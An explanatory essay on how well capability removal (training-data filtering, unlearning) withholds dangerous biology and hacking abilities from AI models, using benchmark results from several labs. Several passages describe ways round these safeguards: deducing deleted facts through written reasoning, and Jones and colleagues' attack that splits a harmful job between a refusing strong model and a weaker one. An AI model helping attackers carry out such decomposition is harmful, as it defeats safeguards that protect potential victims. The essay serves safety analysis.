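Treutlein and colleagues found that models' ability to infer facts from hints in their training data was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. They also wrote the training material to repeat the necessary hints many times, which ordinary text is less likely to do. The filtered biology models had read hundreds of billions of tokens, including much general biology, but still scored about the same as guessing on questions that did not show the answer options. Any hints that got past the filter were not enough for models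 of that size to recover the missing knowledge.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans found a sharper limit the same year. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models could combine the two facts if they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

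That limit offers less protection now that leading models routinely reason in writing before they answer. A model may be able to deduce a deleted fact from the facts that remain. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Ann is Tom's grandmother but leaves the facts that Ann is Mary's mother and Mary is Tom's mother. A user can still get the deleted fact by asking the model to work it out. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of the other two facts as well, and one fact from every other chain of reasoning that leads to the same conclusion.

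In 2024, Ruihan Wu and colleagues gave the name "deep unlearning" to the stricter goal of removing a fact so that it can't be deduced from other facts the model retains. They tested existing unlearning methods on sets of related facts and found that the methods either left the target fact deducible or also removed many unrelated facts.

In 2025, Changsheng Wang and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning methods could remove sensitive information from a reasoning model's final answers while leaving it in the reasoning that came before them. Unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, so the written reasoning may have exposed information that was never removed, rather than information the model rebuilt. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to run the same test on an oracle model that had never learned the information.

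### Hacking ability that nobody taught

Some abilities depend less on particular facts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to a limited group of organisations, was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into an exploit primitive and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. A primitive is a small foothold, such as being able to change a piece of memory.

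According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic also observed that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and fixing flaws. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that AISI sees a wider trend in which the ability to attack computers is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

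An exploit writer has to read unfamiliar code, track what is in memory, guess what will go wrong, test the guess and try again. A programmer who fixes bugs does the same. If a model's ability to write exploits comes from these general skills, its developer has no malware-specific training to leave out.

Later models support the by-product account but also complicate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had no specific training on cyber tasks and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. One test gives models 250 attempts at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to *It was in the system card*, a blog post about the published figures, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 succeeded 131 times and Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times. The success rate therefore rose about sixfold from one Opus model to the next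 without specific training on cyber tasks.

But Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 on this test while matching or beating it on many tests of other abilities, so general skill does not fully determine a model's hacking skill. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says the gap is deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Mythos Preview had no such training either and still became exceptionally good at hacking.

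Kimi K3 is another awkward case. It comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. British and American government testers examined it in July 2026 with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a given flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did much worse than the leading American models, but better than the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Evidently a model can be good at programming without being very good at hacking, at least for a while.

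### Two attempts to hold hacking back

ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Mythos Preview's limited launch. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, judged its cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its other abilities had improved. A modestly successful selective reduction would produce this result, but so could ordinary variation between models. Telling the two apart would require a second Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

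Moonshot AI made that kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after pretraining). Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. (Maier also writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.) Moonshot removed both the material and the tasks but kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports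 that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what any model can do in hacking.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The table includes two other scores on the same test from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

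| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The full training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. Removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, leaving about five sixths of it.

The removal looks slightly more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. It looks less effective from the attacker's side. Each version of K3.1 Pro had three attempts at a task. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the share solved would be:

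1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% then corresponds to a 54% chance per attempt, and 81% to a 43% chance. With a fourth attempt, the released model would solve 89% of the tasks, nearly matching the 90.5% score. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a fourth attempt would help less than this, but the estimate shows roughly how small an obstacle the removal created.

Moonshot's experiment changed only the later stages of training, so the released model inherited Kimi K3's existing security knowledge, which was enough to solve a third of the tasks. Removing security material before pretraining might lower the score further, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter worked much better when they used it from the start.

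The comparison also measures only how well the two models, as they came out of training, exploit flaws when given a hint. It does not test how much of the missing 9.5 points fine-tuning would restore. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model on their own security exercises, or could put published descriptions of similar exploits into the prompt. The comparison does not measure an attack on a whole network either, in which the model has to find its own way from one machine to the next.

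AISI has since tested the released model on that kind of attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring how far an attacker can get. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Its developer had tried to make it worse at hacking, yet anyone could download it within about five months of Mythos 5's restricted release.

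### Combining models that are each safe

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse a combination of models even if each one is safe alone. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less. An attacker splits a harmful job into parts, sends the difficult but harmless parts to the strong model, and sends the easy but harmful parts to the weak one.

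In some of the experiments, a person divided the job. In others, the weak model divided it by generating harmless tasks related to the goal, passing them to the strong model, and using the solutions as examples for its own work. The combinations produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative posts much more often than either model did alone, without the strong model having to produce anything malicious.

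An example with invented numbers shows why combining models works so well. Suppose a job has four difficult but ordinary programming steps and one step that requires knowledge of malware. A strong model with its malware knowledge removed succeeds at each ordinary step 95% of the time but never at the malware step. A weak model succeeds at each ordinary step 30% of the time and at the malware step 80% of the time.

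| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.95⁴ × 0 | 0% |
| Weak model alone | 0.30⁴ × 0.80 | 0.6% |
| Strong model for ordinary steps, weak model for the last | 0.95⁴ × 0.80 | 65% |

A safety test of either model would look reassuring, and the removal would have worked exactly as intended.

This is much like how attackers use code-reuse gadgets, except that the pieces are answers to ordinary programming requests. The model's owner can't remove them without making the model useless to programmers. A program's owner can at least reduce the supply of gadgets, which have to come from code on the machine under attack. A model's owner has less control, because the pieces of an AI-assisted attack can come from any model the attacker can reach, including other companies' models.

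The strong models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were safe because they refused; no capability had been removed from them. Removal might work somewhat better than refusal. If the last step in the table needed knowledge so specialised that no available model had it, the weak model's 80% would fall to zero and the combination would fail. But every developer of a sufficiently good model would have to leave the knowledge out, because users of the other models could get it from any model that had it.

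### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

Filtering lowered the biology models' scores on the proxy questions to about chance, while Moonshot's removal took away a sixth of the improvement in hacking. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the subject alone. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of much smaller models from the beginning, while Moonshot started late with a model of nearly three trillion parameters. But there is also good reason to expect removal to work better for biology than for hacking.

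Much of biology consists of facts that nobody could deduce. The effect of a particular change to a protein depends on the history of life and the details of chemistry, and researchers had to discover it by experiment. A model that was not trained on the result cannot deduce it, so someone has to supply it in a prompt or through further training.

Hacking is different because an attacker can usually get most of the facts from the target. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code, the finished program and a hint. This was in effect an open-book exam, and the filtered biology models did well on those too. If an exploit fails, the model can also see whether the program crashed or kept running and change its approach. A model that understands code can therefore make up for what it wasn't taught by experimenting, as a human programmer would.

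A capable programming model could therefore score no better than chance on WMDP's computer-security questions and still write working exploits for code someone gives it.

Biological work and hacking can both depend on general skill and specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues warn that WMDP does not measure whether a model could help with real biological work, which may also require skill with tools and images. Hacking involves facts worth withholding, such as the details of an unpublished flaw. For each ability, a developer might do better to ask what an attacker would still lack with a model that had excellent general skills and an internet connection. Removal can withhold that part if the other models available to the attacker also lack it.

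Filtering all programming out of the shop's assistant would also remove the skill from which malware writing can be rebuilt. A programming assistant needs that skill, so its developer can remove only narrower material, as Moonshot did.

### What a higher cost buys

Removal is still useful because attackers have limited time, money and expertise. A person who knows nothing about the subject can use a dangerous answer that the model gives them, but if they have to find the right papers first, they need to know what to look for and how to recognise a bad source. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test skipped this step by putting the right abstract in the prompt.

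Delaying a capability is also useful. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber tasks, and its later results suggest that the gap has roughly held. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when a new ability will be available without a closed model's protections. Software owners can use those months to fix flaws, and a developer who makes the next open model somewhat worse at exploiting flaws gives them a little more time.

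Making a task harder deters people more when they have to do the extra work themselves. Finding and judging scientific papers takes skilled human work, which an attacker can't repeat automatically. Retrying an exploit takes only more computing, because the model does the work. Removing the same amount of capability is therefore likely to protect better against misuse of biology than against hacking.

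Removing hacking skill also hurts defenders, who need the same skill to find flaws and fix them. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review. Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5 let every user search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Removing the skill could not easily separate these two uses.

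When a developer removes a capability from a model, attackers may already be able to get it from another one. Moonshot's reduction was small, but it mattered because it lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the exploit test from 90.5%, clearly better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, to 81%, slightly worse. An attacker who wanted only to write that kind of exploit therefore gained little from Kimi's release. An attacker who wanted to break into a whole network gained more, since no open-weight model had previously done as well on AISI's ranges.
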